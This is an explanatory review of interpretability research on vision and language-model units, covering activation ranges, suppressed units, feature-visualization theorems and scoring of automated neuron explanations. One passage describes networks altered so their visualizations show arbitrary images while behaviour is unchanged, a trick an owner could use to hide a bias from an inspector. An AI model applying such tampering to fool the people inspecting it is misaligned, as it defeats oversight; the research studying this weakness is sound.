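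*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) proposes that a neuron in a language model can represent several concepts, each in its own range of activations. Its evidence includes Llama's activations on news articles. For any one concept, a neuron's activations roughly follow a bell curve. The curves for different concepts overlap only a little in the neurons most relevant to a concept, and heavily in the least relevant ones. Among seven polysemantic GPT-2 neurons examined more closely, most had distinct average activations and limited overlap across 14 classes of text.

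If this is right, a label such as "sport between 1 and 2, politics between 3 and 4" could describe a polysemantic neuron better than a list of its top examples. But the neurons with the clearest separation were selected partly for their relevance, and one of the GPT-2 examples has completely overlapping curves, so ranges can't help describe that neuron.

### Units that respond to something missing

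Some units are more active when a particular concept is absent, and their top examples can't show which concept it is. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) define a unit as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation. For example, a unit could receive a positive signal from a detector of collie fur and a negative signal from a detector of another breed's snout. The images that activate it most would show collies without that snout. A person looking at them would notice the fur but have no reason to think of the snout, which is one of countless things the images don't contain.

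Hesse and colleagues suggest looking for the image patches that activate a unit least, because these patches contain whatever suppresses the unit. They measure activation before the network replaces negative values with zero. To test whether the patches cause the suppression, they pasted a small patch into a random corner of each of the 100 photographs that activate a unit most. The table gives the average activations for units in the last layer before the classifier.

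| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

In the two convolutional networks, the least activating patches removed most of the activation, while random patches had little effect. The result is less convincing in the vision transformer (ViT-B/16), where the average fell slightly, to −0.17, even with the patch that normally activates the unit most.

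A formula containing NOT doesn't show that the excluded concept suppresses the unit. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in the concepts that Mu and Andreas's formulas exclude, the activation fell no further than with a random patch. A formula such as "street AND NOT car" means only that the active areas don't overlap with cars, which may have no effect on the unit. Linear explanations can also miss suppression if they use activations after negative values have been set to zero, because a strongly suppressed unit then looks the same as an inactive one.

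The patch experiment shows that suppression occurs, but not that people could name what is missing. Hesse and colleagues give examples from selected channels, such as one that responds to Border Collies and appears to be suppressed by features of Leonbergers, a similar breed. They argue that ruling out similar classes is especially useful for telling breeds apart. The human experiments with two photographs gave participants some information about suppression because half of the reference images came from the bottom of the range, whereas an explanation made up of only the top nine images gives none.

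The absence of a feature can also affect a network's decisions. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion appeared beside a coloured patch. A standard correction discouraged the networks from using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. The networks still seemed to use a missing patch as evidence of malignancy, and they recognized only 17% of malignant lesions when a patch was present. Correcting for both uses of the patch raised this to 43%.

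### Do the weaker activations matter?

Explanations that cover only strong activations could still be useful, because the next layer multiplies each activation by a weight, which gives strong activations more influence than weak ones. If weak activations hardly affect the network's output, it doesn't matter much that nobody can explain them.

Oikarinen and Weng measured this influence directly by setting each channel of ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recording how much the accuracy and the loss (the error measure used in training) changed for each photograph. They calculated what share of the total change, whether helpful or harmful, came from the photographs that activated the channel most.

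| Photographs included | First layer | Last block | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Top 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The defence is right that individual photographs with the strongest activations have more influence. One from the top 0.2% has about 7.6 times the average influence, and about ten times in the last block. But these photographs are so few that together they account for only 1.5% of a channel's effect. An explanation based on 15 photographs, the top 0.03%, directly covers about a quarter of 1% of that effect.

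La Rosa and colleagues found a similar balance in ResNet18, where masking any one of the five ranges changed between 10% and 14% of the network's predictions (last column of their table). Masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9%, which again suggests that each strong activation has an unusually large effect. The other ranges have similar total effects because they contain many more activations.

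These experiments measure effects on the output, which is more relevant than the raw amount of activation. The amount depends on the shape of a unit's distribution. If activations are exponentially distributed, with many weak values and progressively fewer strong ones, the top fraction p of inputs contributes this share of the total:

share = p · (1 + ln(1/p))

The top 1% of activations make up 0.01 × (1 + 4.6) ≈ 5.6% of the unit's total activation, and the rest make up more than 94%. The same formula gives 1.4%, 9.8% and 33% for the top 0.2%, 2% and 10%. Oikarinen and Weng measured very similar effects of 1.5%, 10.2% and 31.4%, which would make sense if an activation's effect were roughly proportional to its size. The match may be partly luck, since their figures average over layers that behave quite differently.

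The defence works much better for a sparse unit. If a unit is active on only 2% of inputs, and its activations on those inputs are exponentially distributed, the top 1% of all inputs contributes about 85% of its total activation. An explanation of the top percentile would then cover most of what the unit does. Sparse autoencoder latents are trained to be sparse, which is one reason to test them separately at different activation intervals. The effect of ResNet-50's channels is far less concentrated on average, and even in the last block the top 10% of photographs account for less than half of it.

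## For which units can feature visualization be reliable in principle?

A correct feature visualization can still miss much of what activates a unit, as a picture of snow would for the ResNet-50 neuron that also responds to dogs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) prove theorems about what someone must already know about a unit to predict its activations from its visualization. They also report experiments on networks they altered and on an ordinary one.

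### Changing the visualizations but not the behaviour

Geirhos and colleagues added a small circuit to GoogLeNet that distinguishes photographs from images generated during feature visualization. The two kinds look so different that the circuit classified 99.49% of held-out images correctly. The altered units respond to photographs as before, but during feature visualization they output a different signal, which the researchers can choose freely. In one version, the visualizations showed the Mona Lisa, and in another, every output unit had the visualization of a different class. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

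They also altered a ResNet-50 without using a detector. Feature visualizations activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so the researchers added a signal that stays at zero unless the activation is higher than any photograph produces. This left accuracy unchanged but gave all 512 channels in one layer almost the same visualization, although the channels still responded differently to photographs.

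These networks prove that a unit's behaviour on photographs doesn't determine its visualization. The optimization moves through images unlike any photograph, so the result depends on how the unit responds to those images, which training on photographs does little to constrain directly. This matters most to someone inspecting a network that another party trained, such as a regulator, because the owner could use a similar trick to hide a bias. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that an inspector who knew about one trick could look for it, but the owner could switch to another. These networks don't show that ordinary training produces such circuits.

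But ordinary networks do contain dead channels, and these have visualizations too. Geirhos and colleagues found 156 dead channels in ResNet-50 (0.69%) and none in GoogLeNet, using the whole ImageNet training set. The visualizations of five random dead channels in ResNet-50 looked no different from those of five live ones. A detailed visualization is therefore not evidence that a unit does anything when the network classifies photographs.

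### Do visualizations and photographs activate the same units?

In the altered GoogLeNet, photographs and visualizations activate the same unit through different paths in the network. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in an unaltered GoogLeNet. They used the output units because each one stands for a known class. If the visualization for the crocodile unit shows how the network recognizes crocodiles, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of crocodiles do.

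They measured this with a rank correlation. For two images, they ranked all the activations in a layer from lowest to highest and calculated how well the rankings agreed. They then placed each layer's result on a scale between two baselines:

score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_vis is the average similarity between visualizations and photographs of the same class, s_same is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and s_diff is the similarity between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means that visualizations resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble each other. A score of 0 means that they resemble them no more than photographs of other classes do. Comparing every pair of photographs would have taken about 1,800 years, so the researchers used ten random classes with ten visualizations each and compared only a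 sample of the pairs.

The score was close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues would accept differences in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures. But they argue that an image meant to explain how the network recognizes crocodiles should activate the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects, much as a photo of a crocodile does. The rise in the last third offers only limited reassurance, because the optimization directly maximizes the output unit, and the layers just before it have to supply whatever activates it.

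Visualizations might fail the check only because they are unfamiliar to the network. To test this, the researchers recalculated the baselines with two other collections of photographs, one of new pictures of ImageNet's classes and one of only objects outside those classes. Two photographs of the same class were still much more alike than a visualization and a photograph were, except in the last few layers. So an ordinary change of dataset can't explain the result, although visualizations may be far more unusual than either collection.

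The low scores may also partly reflect layout. The largest layer supplied 802,816 values per image, one for each channel at each position, so the correlation compares images position by position. A visualization that repeats crocodile skin across the whole image could activate the same channels as a photograph of one crocodile, but in different places. Averaging each channel over its positions first would show how much of the gap remains. The score is also sensitive to small differences in layers where the baselines are close together, although the researchers left out layers where they differed by less than 0.01. I would therefore trust the broad pattern more than the exact value for any one layer.

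Passing the check wouldn't prove that a visualization is right, either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass, in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic visualization of a cow on grass would pass the check but wrongly suggest that the unit responds to cows.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method that starts from a photograph instead of random noise. It alters the photograph to raise the unit's activation, with a penalty for changing the activations in an earlier layer. In a similar check, ordinary visualizations again did badly, but the accentuated photographs resembled natural images of their class even more than those images resembled each other. The method partly builds in this result, because the penalty keeps the earlier activations close to those of a real photograph.

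The paper also tested people on photographs that activate a unit strongly but differ from its top exemplars. Participants chose which of two similar photographs also activated the unit. They scored 50.3% without an explanation, 55.9% with natural exemplars and 58.4% with accentuated photographs. The paper reports a significant advantage for its method (p = 0.021), but this is hard to reconcile with standard errors of about five points on each average. Accentuation explains a unit's response to one photograph at a time, so it also has a narrower aim than feature visualization.

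Görgün and colleagues found another sign that visualizations can mislead. They had ResNet-50 classify visualizations of its own output classes, and it assigned only 21% of those made with the standard method to the intended class, and 29% of those made with MACO. Maximizing one output doesn't stop others from rising higher. Their own method, VITAL, reached 99.9%, probably because it creates images whose activations resemble those of real photographs of the class.

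### Predicting a unit from its extremes

Geirhos and colleagues prove theorems about a problem that better images can't remove. They treat a unit as a function f that turns an image x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, into an activation between 0 and 1. The visualization consists of the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those activations. This setup is generous to feature visualization, because in practice the optimization may find only a local maximum, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes.

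An observer can then use any rule to predict f(x) for every other image. The theorems concern the rule's largest error. Always guessing the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation limits this error to half of the unit's range, so a useful visualization has to let the observer guarantee a smaller one.

A unit with a single input is enough to show why it often can't. Suppose x is the brightness of a plain image, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and compare two units:

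f(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

g(x) = min(1, 2x)

Unit f stays at 0 until mid-grey and then climbs to 1. Unit g climbs to 1 by mid-grey and stays there. For both, a black image gives 0 and a white image gives 1, so they can have the same visualization, but they differ at every brightness in between. At mid-grey, f is 0 and g is 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. An observer can't even tell whether mid-grey is closer to the unit's maximum or its minimum. (The flat stretches mean that black is not the only minimum of f, nor white the only maximum of g. Tilting them very slightly removes the ties and leaves almost the same gap.)

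The units f and g differ by 0.5 on average across all brightnesses, so any set of predictions has an average error of at least 0.25 for one of them.

Knowing more about the unit helps only if it rules out one member of each such pair. The table shows the largest error an observer could still make, as a share of the unit's range.

| What the observer knows about the unit | Largest error | Can the observer tell whether an activation is nearer the maximum or minimum? |
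|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | No |
| It belongs to a neural network | 1/2 | No |
| The network is the best fit to some training data | 1/2 | No |
| It is piecewise linear | 1/2 | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as inputs increase | 1/2 | No |
| It is convex (it never curves downwards) | at least 1/4 | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | 1/2, unless the limit is tight | Only if the limit is tight |
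| It is linear, with several inputs | up to 1/2 | No |
| It is linear, with one input | 0 | Yes |
| It is constant | 0 | Yes |

Units f and g account for the first five rows. Both are piecewise linear and monotonically increasing, and a small network can compute either. Each is the best fit to some training data. For example, f is the best fit if inputs of brightness x have the label "1" in a fraction f(x) of cases. The theorem allows any training data, so it doesn't take into account that real networks learn from photographs.

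Convexity excludes g, but it allows both f and the straight line h(x) = x. At a brightness of 0.7, f is 0.4 and h is 0.7, which are on opposite sides of the midpoint. If the observer knows instead that the slope never exceeds 1, f and g are both excluded because they have slopes of 2. The only function that goes from 0 at black to 1 at white is then h, so the visualization determines the unit completely.

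Networks trained to withstand tiny image changes tend to have gentler slopes, so they should be easier to visualize. That fits the unusually clear visualizations that Zimmermann and colleagues found for the robust ResNet-50. But gentler slopes don't guarantee this in practice. Geirhos and colleagues made the visualizations in a layer of a robust ResNet-50 almost identical too, while the network's accuracy fell only from 63.9% to 63.8%.

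### Linear units

It seems surprising that the guarantee fails even for linear units, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs, f(x) = w · x + b. The reason is the limit on pixel values. To maximize a linear unit, the optimization sets every pixel with a positive weight to 1 and every pixel with a negative weight to 0, so the image reveals the signs of the weights but not their sizes. Consider two units with two pixels each:

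f(x) = 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1

g(x) = 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9

The units f and g both reach 1 when the first pixel is white and the second black, and 0 when the colours are swapped. But if both pixels are white, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. In their proof, Geirhos and colleagues treat some linear units as exceptions, including any whose minimum is an all-black image. This is too optimistic, because 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both have their minimum when the pixels are black and their maximum when they are white, yet their values differ when only one pixel is white.

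The result changes if the optimization limits the overall magnitude of the image instead of each pixel, as Erhan and colleagues did in 2009. Among all images x of length r, the one that maximizes a linear unit points in the same direction as its weights:

x* = r · w / ‖w‖

The visualization is now a picture of the weights, so it determines the function up to scale and offset. The two extreme activations, b + r‖w‖ and b − r‖w‖, determine the scale and offset. In the example, the visualization of f is mostly the first pixel and that of g mostly the second, so they are easy to tell apart. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about unbounded inputs, and add that a regularizer could make linear units predictable even with bounded pixels. This would be a use for regularizers beyond making images look natural.

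Feature visualization can be reliable for linear units, but this is of limited use. A unit in the first layer is linear before the network replaces negative values with zero, but researchers can read its weights directly. Deeper units need visualizing because their weights are hard to read, but they aren't linear.

### What the theorems imply about trained units

The theorems describe the worst case. For every unit that an observer reads correctly, there is another with the same visualization that the observer would misread, but the theorems don't establish how often training produces either kind. They are therefore consistent with people doing better than chance with feature visualizations, as they did in the two-photograph task. Geirhos and colleagues point out that observers have no known way to tell beforehand which kind of unit they are looking at.

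Geirhos and colleagues also argue that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. This makes the counterexamples plausible, but many simple functions never appear in trained networks. Estimating how common the counterexamples are would require knowing which functions networks tend to learn from realistic data, which they leave as an open problem. For now, tests on randomly drawn units are better evidence about trained networks than the theorems are, at least for the activations the tests cover.

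The theorems also apply to natural exemplars, since two functions can share their top nine photographs and differ on all the others. Researchers can even alter a network so that its exemplars mislead. Because the theorems apply to both exemplars and visualizations, they can't explain why people do better with exemplars. But exemplars automatically pass the layer-by-layer check, because they are photographs and the network processes them as photographs. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the different processing of visualizations might explain the gap, which is plausible but untested.

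The researchers tested one prediction of the theory, that people should find simpler units easier to interpret. For 84 units in GoogLeNet, they started from highly activating photographs, ran feature visualization, and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction from one step to the next. Units whose gradient turned less at the start tended to have higher human interpretability scores (a rank correlation of −0.36, p = 0.001). The correlation weakened when they included all 512 steps, and another measure of linearity showed no relationship (0.02). They tried several measures and step counts, so the one clear result may be partly due to chance. They call the evidence preliminary.

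### Designing units or adding assumptions

Researchers could also build networks from units that are easier to analyse. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposes layers that multiply pairs of linear functions. Leaving out constant terms, each output of such a layer is a sum of squares:

f(x) = λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

The patterns e₁, e₂ and so on are called eigenvectors, and the weights λ can be positive or negative. Among images of a fixed length, the eigenvector with the largest weight maximizes f. A feature visualization would therefore recover only one term of the sum, though it would recover that term exactly. Two units could have the same largest and smallest terms but differ in all the others. Researchers can calculate the full list of eigenvectors and weights without optimization, and this list completely determines the unit.

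*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) applies this to handwritten digits. The most important positive eigenvector for each digit shows a typical curve segment or resembles the whole digit, and other eigenvectors show different parts. In networks trained without regularization, some eigenvectors concentrate on stray pixels, which reveals overfitting. These results are encouraging, but the images are small and the method requires bilinear layers. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) also warns that the number of first-layer eigenvectors grows exponentially with the number of layers, so a complete description of a deep network could be too long to read.

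More recent guarantees concern other kinds of explanation. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) finds a smallest set of concepts that fixes a network's prediction, whatever values the remaining concepts take. The proof requires a limit on the concepts' values and a linear layer immediately after the concepts. Many modern networks don't limit these values, so the method can offer them only a statistical guarantee based on samples.

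*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses a statistical guarantee for concept labels. It borrows from learning theory to limit the gap between how well a label matches a neuron on a test dataset and how well it matches in general. A textbook bound shows how this can work. If someone scores 1,000 candidate labels by the share of 10,000 random inputs on which each is right, then with 95% probability every score is within

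√( ln(2 × 1,000 / 0.05) / (2 × 10,000) ) ≈ 0.023

of its true value. The bound needs no assumption about the neuron's shape, because it covers average performance on inputs from the same source and not every possible image. It makes the score trustworthy without making it high, so a label that is right on 60% of the test inputs will be right on about 60% of new ones. Feature visualizations could get the same kind of guarantee if people or a program used them to predict activations on randomly drawn photographs.

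## Do written explanations fit ordinary neurons in language models?

Researchers test written explanations of language-model neurons by using them to predict the neurons' activations on new text. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) did this for every ordinary neuron in one network rather than a selection. Most of the explanations predicted the activations very poorly.

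### Explain, simulate, score

Bills and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Like other language models, it divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron produces one activation per token. They looked at the neurons in its 48 MLP layers, which process each token separately. Each layer has 6,400 neurons, for a total of 307,200.

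The researchers searched a large sample of text for the excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe a sample of 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens, with the top five used for the explanation. The seminar notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), *Automated Interpretability*, instead describe 50,000 excerpts, with the top 20 used. GPT-4, a much larger model, received these excerpts as a list of tokens with their activations and wrote a short phrase to explain them. GPT-4 then read new excerpts and, using only this phrase, predicted the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if the phrase doesn't help.

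A correlation doesn't measure whether the errors matter to the network. Bills and colleagues therefore also replaced some neurons' real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much GPT-2's predictions of the next token changed:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D(simulated) is the change caused by the simulated activations, and D(average) is the change caused by setting the neuron to its average. As in the similar test on ResNet-50, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than using the average. According to Atkinson and Feucht, this test takes a lot of compute, and the correlation was a reasonable substitute.

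OpenAI reported in its announcement, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, count about 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, or 0.55% of the total. Atkinson and Feucht report that about 98.5% of neurons scored below 0.72 and that the average in layer 10 was 0.147. A typical explanation in that layer therefore accounts for only about 2% of the variation in its neuron's activation (0.147 squared).

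The successes are also unevenly distributed. Lee and colleagues found that most of the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons were in the early layers, and Bills and colleagues found that scores dropped sharply in larger models. So the method doesn't generalize well across units. But a low score doesn't prove that a neuron has no simple meaning, because GPT-4 may have missed it. OpenAI acknowledged that people wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, and people were also better at simulating activations.

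Bills and colleagues got much higher scores for directions, which are mixtures of neurons. They started with random mixtures in layer 10, then alternated between explaining each mixture and adjusting it so that its activations came closer to those predicted from the explanation. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718. Because this procedure directly raises the score, the result shows that GPT-4 can explain some directions in layer 10, but not how well it can explain a typical one.

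### Random neurons and pre-selected neurons

Lee and colleagues wanted to find better prompts for the explaining model, but their experiments also show how much the choice of neurons affects the score. They randomly sampled the same number of neurons from every layer, and because the layers are all the same size, every neuron had an equal chance of being chosen. They drew a second sample only from neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's published results. GPT-4 wrote the explanations, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 simulated the activations.

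With the original prompt, the random neurons averaged 0.12 and the pre-selected neurons 0.23. Every pre-selected neuron had previously scored above 0.35, so their new average was below the cutoff used to select them. The weaker simulator probably explains part of this drop, and OpenAI had also refined its published explanations in extra steps. Some drop would also be expected because the neurons were selected using noisy scores.

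The choice of neurons affected the results more than the choice of prompt. When GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, the best new prompt raised the average for random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With the old prompt, pre-selected neurons averaged 0.242.

Pre-selecting neurons can also favour one method over another. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the original prompt scored highest on the pre-selected neurons but not on the random ones. Lee and colleagues point out that the comparison on the pre-selected neurons is biased, because those neurons were chosen for scoring well with the original prompt. The differences were tiny here, but a larger one could easily be mistaken for a real advantage.

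Five of the researchers also rated explanations of pre-selected neurons from 1 to 5, without knowing which prompt had produced them. The explanations GPT-4 wrote with the original prompt received about 4.4. The simulation score for neurons selected in the same way was 0.23, which corresponds to only about 5% of the variance. People can evidently find an explanation convincing even if it poorly predicts the neuron's activation on new text.

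### Top excerpts or random text?

The score also depends on the text for which the simulator has to predict the neuron's activations. In top-and-random scoring, half of the test excerpts come from those that activate the neuron most and half are random. Random-only scoring uses only random excerpts, so it tests the explanation on the text the neuron normally processes.

The same explanation can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose GPT-4 explains an invented neuron as "musical instruments", and the test consists of ten tokens:

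| Token | Source | Real activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| violin | top excerpt | 10 | 10 |
| cello | top excerpt | 9 | 10 |
| flute | top excerpt | 10 | 10 |
| a | top excerpt | 0 | 0 |
| played | top excerpt | 1 | 0 |
| kitchen | random text | 3 | 0 |
| of | random text | 0 | 0 |
| tax | random text | 2 | 0 |
| horn | random text | 0 | 5 |
| green | random text | 3 | 0 |

The correlation over all ten tokens is 0.87, which would put this neuron among the best explained in GPT-2 XL, but the correlation over the five random tokens is −0.59. The explanation misses the weak activations on "kitchen", "tax" and "green", and wrongly predicts one on "horn", which here means a car horn. These errors hardly affect the correlation over all ten tokens because it depends mostly on the large gap between the three instruments and everything else.

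Random-only scoring has its own problem because many neurons are rarely active. If a neuron is active on one token in 10,000, five random excerpts of 64 tokens have only about a 3% chance of including an active token. If they include none, even a perfect explanation can't produce a correlation. Atkinson and Feucht give this as one reason to include the top excerpts. The other is that polysemantic neurons may have no simple explanation, and top-and-random scoring still lets researchers test the method as if polysemanticity had been solved. This is useful for developing the method, but the resulting scores are weaker evidence about the neurons that language models actually have.

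Atkinson and Feucht describe the scores on random text as quite low and the top-and-random scores as more encouraging. The count of neurons above 0.8 uses the more generous top-and-random scoring, and the average of 0.147 for layer 10 apparently does too, so the equivalent figures for random text are presumably even lower. Other researchers can check the explanations at moderate activations, because the project's documentation, reposted on Ecosyste.ms, says the data for each neuron include random samples from several quantiles of activation, as well as top-activating text and a completely random sample.

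### Testing the most confident explanations

Huang and colleagues tested the explanations that scored highest under top-and-random scoring. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations scored at least 0.8. They took each explanation literally, as a claim that the neuron activates above zero on text that fits the explanation and on no other text.

To look for false positives, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and had it put each one into a sentence. The neurons were active on 64% of these. To look for false negatives, they searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether they fit the explanation. The explanations covered only half of the test cases in which the neuron was active. The F1 score, which combines these two rates, averaged 0.56, while explanations paired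 with random neurons scored zero.

For example, a neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not on one about Thursday. Another, explained as "color-related words", was active on violet and pink but not on magenta.

This test is strict because it counts any activation above zero as much as a very strong one, and a rare word such as "magenta" as much as "red". The error rates could therefore be lower on ordinary text, where common words dominate. But these neurons come from the top 0.6%, so explanations of typical neurons would probably do even worse.

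Huang and colleagues give a simple example of how a bad explanation can get a high score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and its explanation is "years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but the original scoring method will detect this only if one of its five random excerpts contains "2001". If 0.1% of excerpts contain "2001", the chance of that is about 0.5%. A test that deliberately includes "2001" would reveal the mistake.

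Among the 300 neurons, the correlation between the F1 score and the original score was −0.1, so the original score did not help identify the more accurate explanations. All of the original scores were between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range would weaken any correlation.

The researchers also tested whether groups of neurons represent a concept better than single neurons do. They trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from the activations of 16 neurons with similar explanations, which raised the F1 score to 0.73. The same kind of training on 16 random neurons gave a score of 0.69, so choosing neurons by their explanations helped very little.

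Finally, Huang and colleagues tested whether the network uses the neurons as their explanations suggest. For a neuron explained as "years", they would give the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is" and replace the neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about another year. If the neuron carries the year, the model's answer should change to match the other prompt. They found no evidence that the neurons played this role. As with ablation, changing one neuron might have no effect if others carry the same information. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using the explanations to edit or control a model than against using them to describe when a neuron is active.

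### Which metrics notice a bad explanation?

Oikarinen and colleagues propose two sanity checks for the metrics that researchers use to score explanations. Both start with a correct label for a unit, make it worse, and check whether the score goes down.

The missing labels test removes the label from a random half of the inputs that have it. This imitates an explanation that is too specific, such as "black cats" for a unit that responds to all cats. The extra labels test adds the label to random inputs until twice as many have it, which imitates an explanation that is too broad, such as "animals" for a unit that responds only to dogs. A metric passes if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, drops by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units. The researchers tried 18 metrics on image and language models, and on simulated units that matched their labels perfectly.

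A hypothetical unit shows why many metrics fail. It is active on 100 of 100,000 inputs, and the correct label applies to exactly those 100, so every metric in the table starts at 1. The scores are for this unit, and the last column gives the study's verdicts.

| Metric | Half the labels removed | Number of labels doubled | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of activating inputs that have the label | 0.50 | 1.00 | fails on extra labels |
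| AUC: chance that the label ranks an activating input above an inactive one | 0.75 | 0.9995 | fails on extra labels |
| Correlation, top-and-random | about 0.58 | usually 1.00 | fails on extra labels |
| Precision: share of labelled inputs that activate the unit | 1.00 | 0.50 | fails on missing labels |
| Accuracy: share of inputs labelled correctly | 0.9995 | 0.9990 | fails both |
| F1: combination of precision and recall | 0.67 | 0.67 | passes |
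| Overlap, as in Network Dissection | 0.50 | 0.50 | passes |
| Correlation, all inputs | 0.71 | 0.71 | passes |

Accuracy hardly changes because nearly all inputs neither activate the unit nor have the label. Top-and-random correlation misses the extra labels for the same reason that the original scoring misses "2001". A test with 25 top inputs and 25 random ones has only about a 2.5% chance of including any of the 100 wrongly labelled inputs. On real units, Oikarinen and colleagues found that top-and-random correlation dropped in only 60% of cases, whereas ordinary correlation dropped in more than 99%. EleutherAI, a research group, also considers simulation scoring biased towards recall, because randomly sampled counterexamples are a weak test of precision.

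Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results when they used real broader categories instead of labels added at random, which nobody would write as an explanation. In another experiment, they scored units with known functions against correct and incorrect labels. On a scale where 1 means that every correct pairing outranks every incorrect one, ordinary correlation averaged 0.88 and top-and-random correlation averaged 0.66.

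Many metrics in common use fail. In one frequent test, people see the inputs that activate a unit most and judge whether the explanation fits them, which measures only recall. Oikarinen and colleagues also consider the 2023 experiment with two photographs close to AUC. The match isn't exact, because participants saw images instead of a phrase, but they too could succeed with too broad an idea of the unit.

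Such a metric can make a method look general when it isn't. A method that explained every neuron as "words in a text" would have perfect recall on every unit in every language model, so it would seem to generalize across both units and networks. Randomly sampling units wouldn't reveal the problem, because the explanation would score perfectly on all of them. Real explanations are less extreme, but Bills and colleagues also found that theirs were overly broad.

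Metrics that fail the missing-labels test favour narrow explanations. The activation rate that SIEVE uses for image networks is one such metric, since it measures how often pictures made from a phrase activate the unit. A phrase that covers only one of a polysemantic unit's meanings can score very well. Oikarinen and colleagues consider passing both tests necessary but not sufficient for a reliable metric.

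### Newer methods

In 2024, the research organization Transluce published a more efficient method for describing neurons in MLP layers. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method uses a model fine-tuned to write descriptions, and that its developers studied how the number of examples and the presentation of activations affect the results. Like most such methods, it works from the text that activates each neuron most.

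Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeuronScope* that a single description is inadequate for polysemantic neurons. Their method asks a language model for broad explanations of the text that activates a neuron most, then splits these into single conditions. It groups similar conditions and treats each group as a separate meaning. It then repeatedly rewrites the explanation of each meaning and keeps the version that best predicts the activations.

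They tested four layers in each of three models and took the 200 most frequently active neurons per layer, or 2,400 in total. This filter excludes rarely active neurons, so the results don't describe a random neuron. The scores are correlations between simulated and real activations, averaged here over each model's four layers:

| Model | Meanings per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
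|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

These scores can't be compared directly with the much lower averages for GPT-2 XL, because Liu and colleagues selected different neurons and used a different simulator. Their method also optimizes each explanation for its own group of strongly activating text, so the score doesn't measure how well the two to five explanations together predict a neuron's activation on ordinary text. The rewriting step tries up to 40 versions and selects by score, so the final scores will be somewhat too high if they come from the same text used for selection.

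The table compares NeuronScope only with an unfinished version of itself, so it shows that rewriting helps, but not that several explanations work better than one. Liu and colleagues also print a few of its explanations beside those from Transluce's older approach. For one neuron in Llama, Transluce's explanation is the names of certain American cities, such as Corvallis and Fort Collins, often near a mention of a university. NeuronScope gives three explanations: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and any town or city in the world. The third includes the other two, so these are hardly separate meanings. It also predicts activity on Paris and Lagos, and only a test that includes such cities can show whether that is wrong.

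In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues warn that crowdsourced evaluations also typically cover only the inputs with the highest activations, which makes their results unreliable. They propose cheaper and more accurate ways to run these evaluations.

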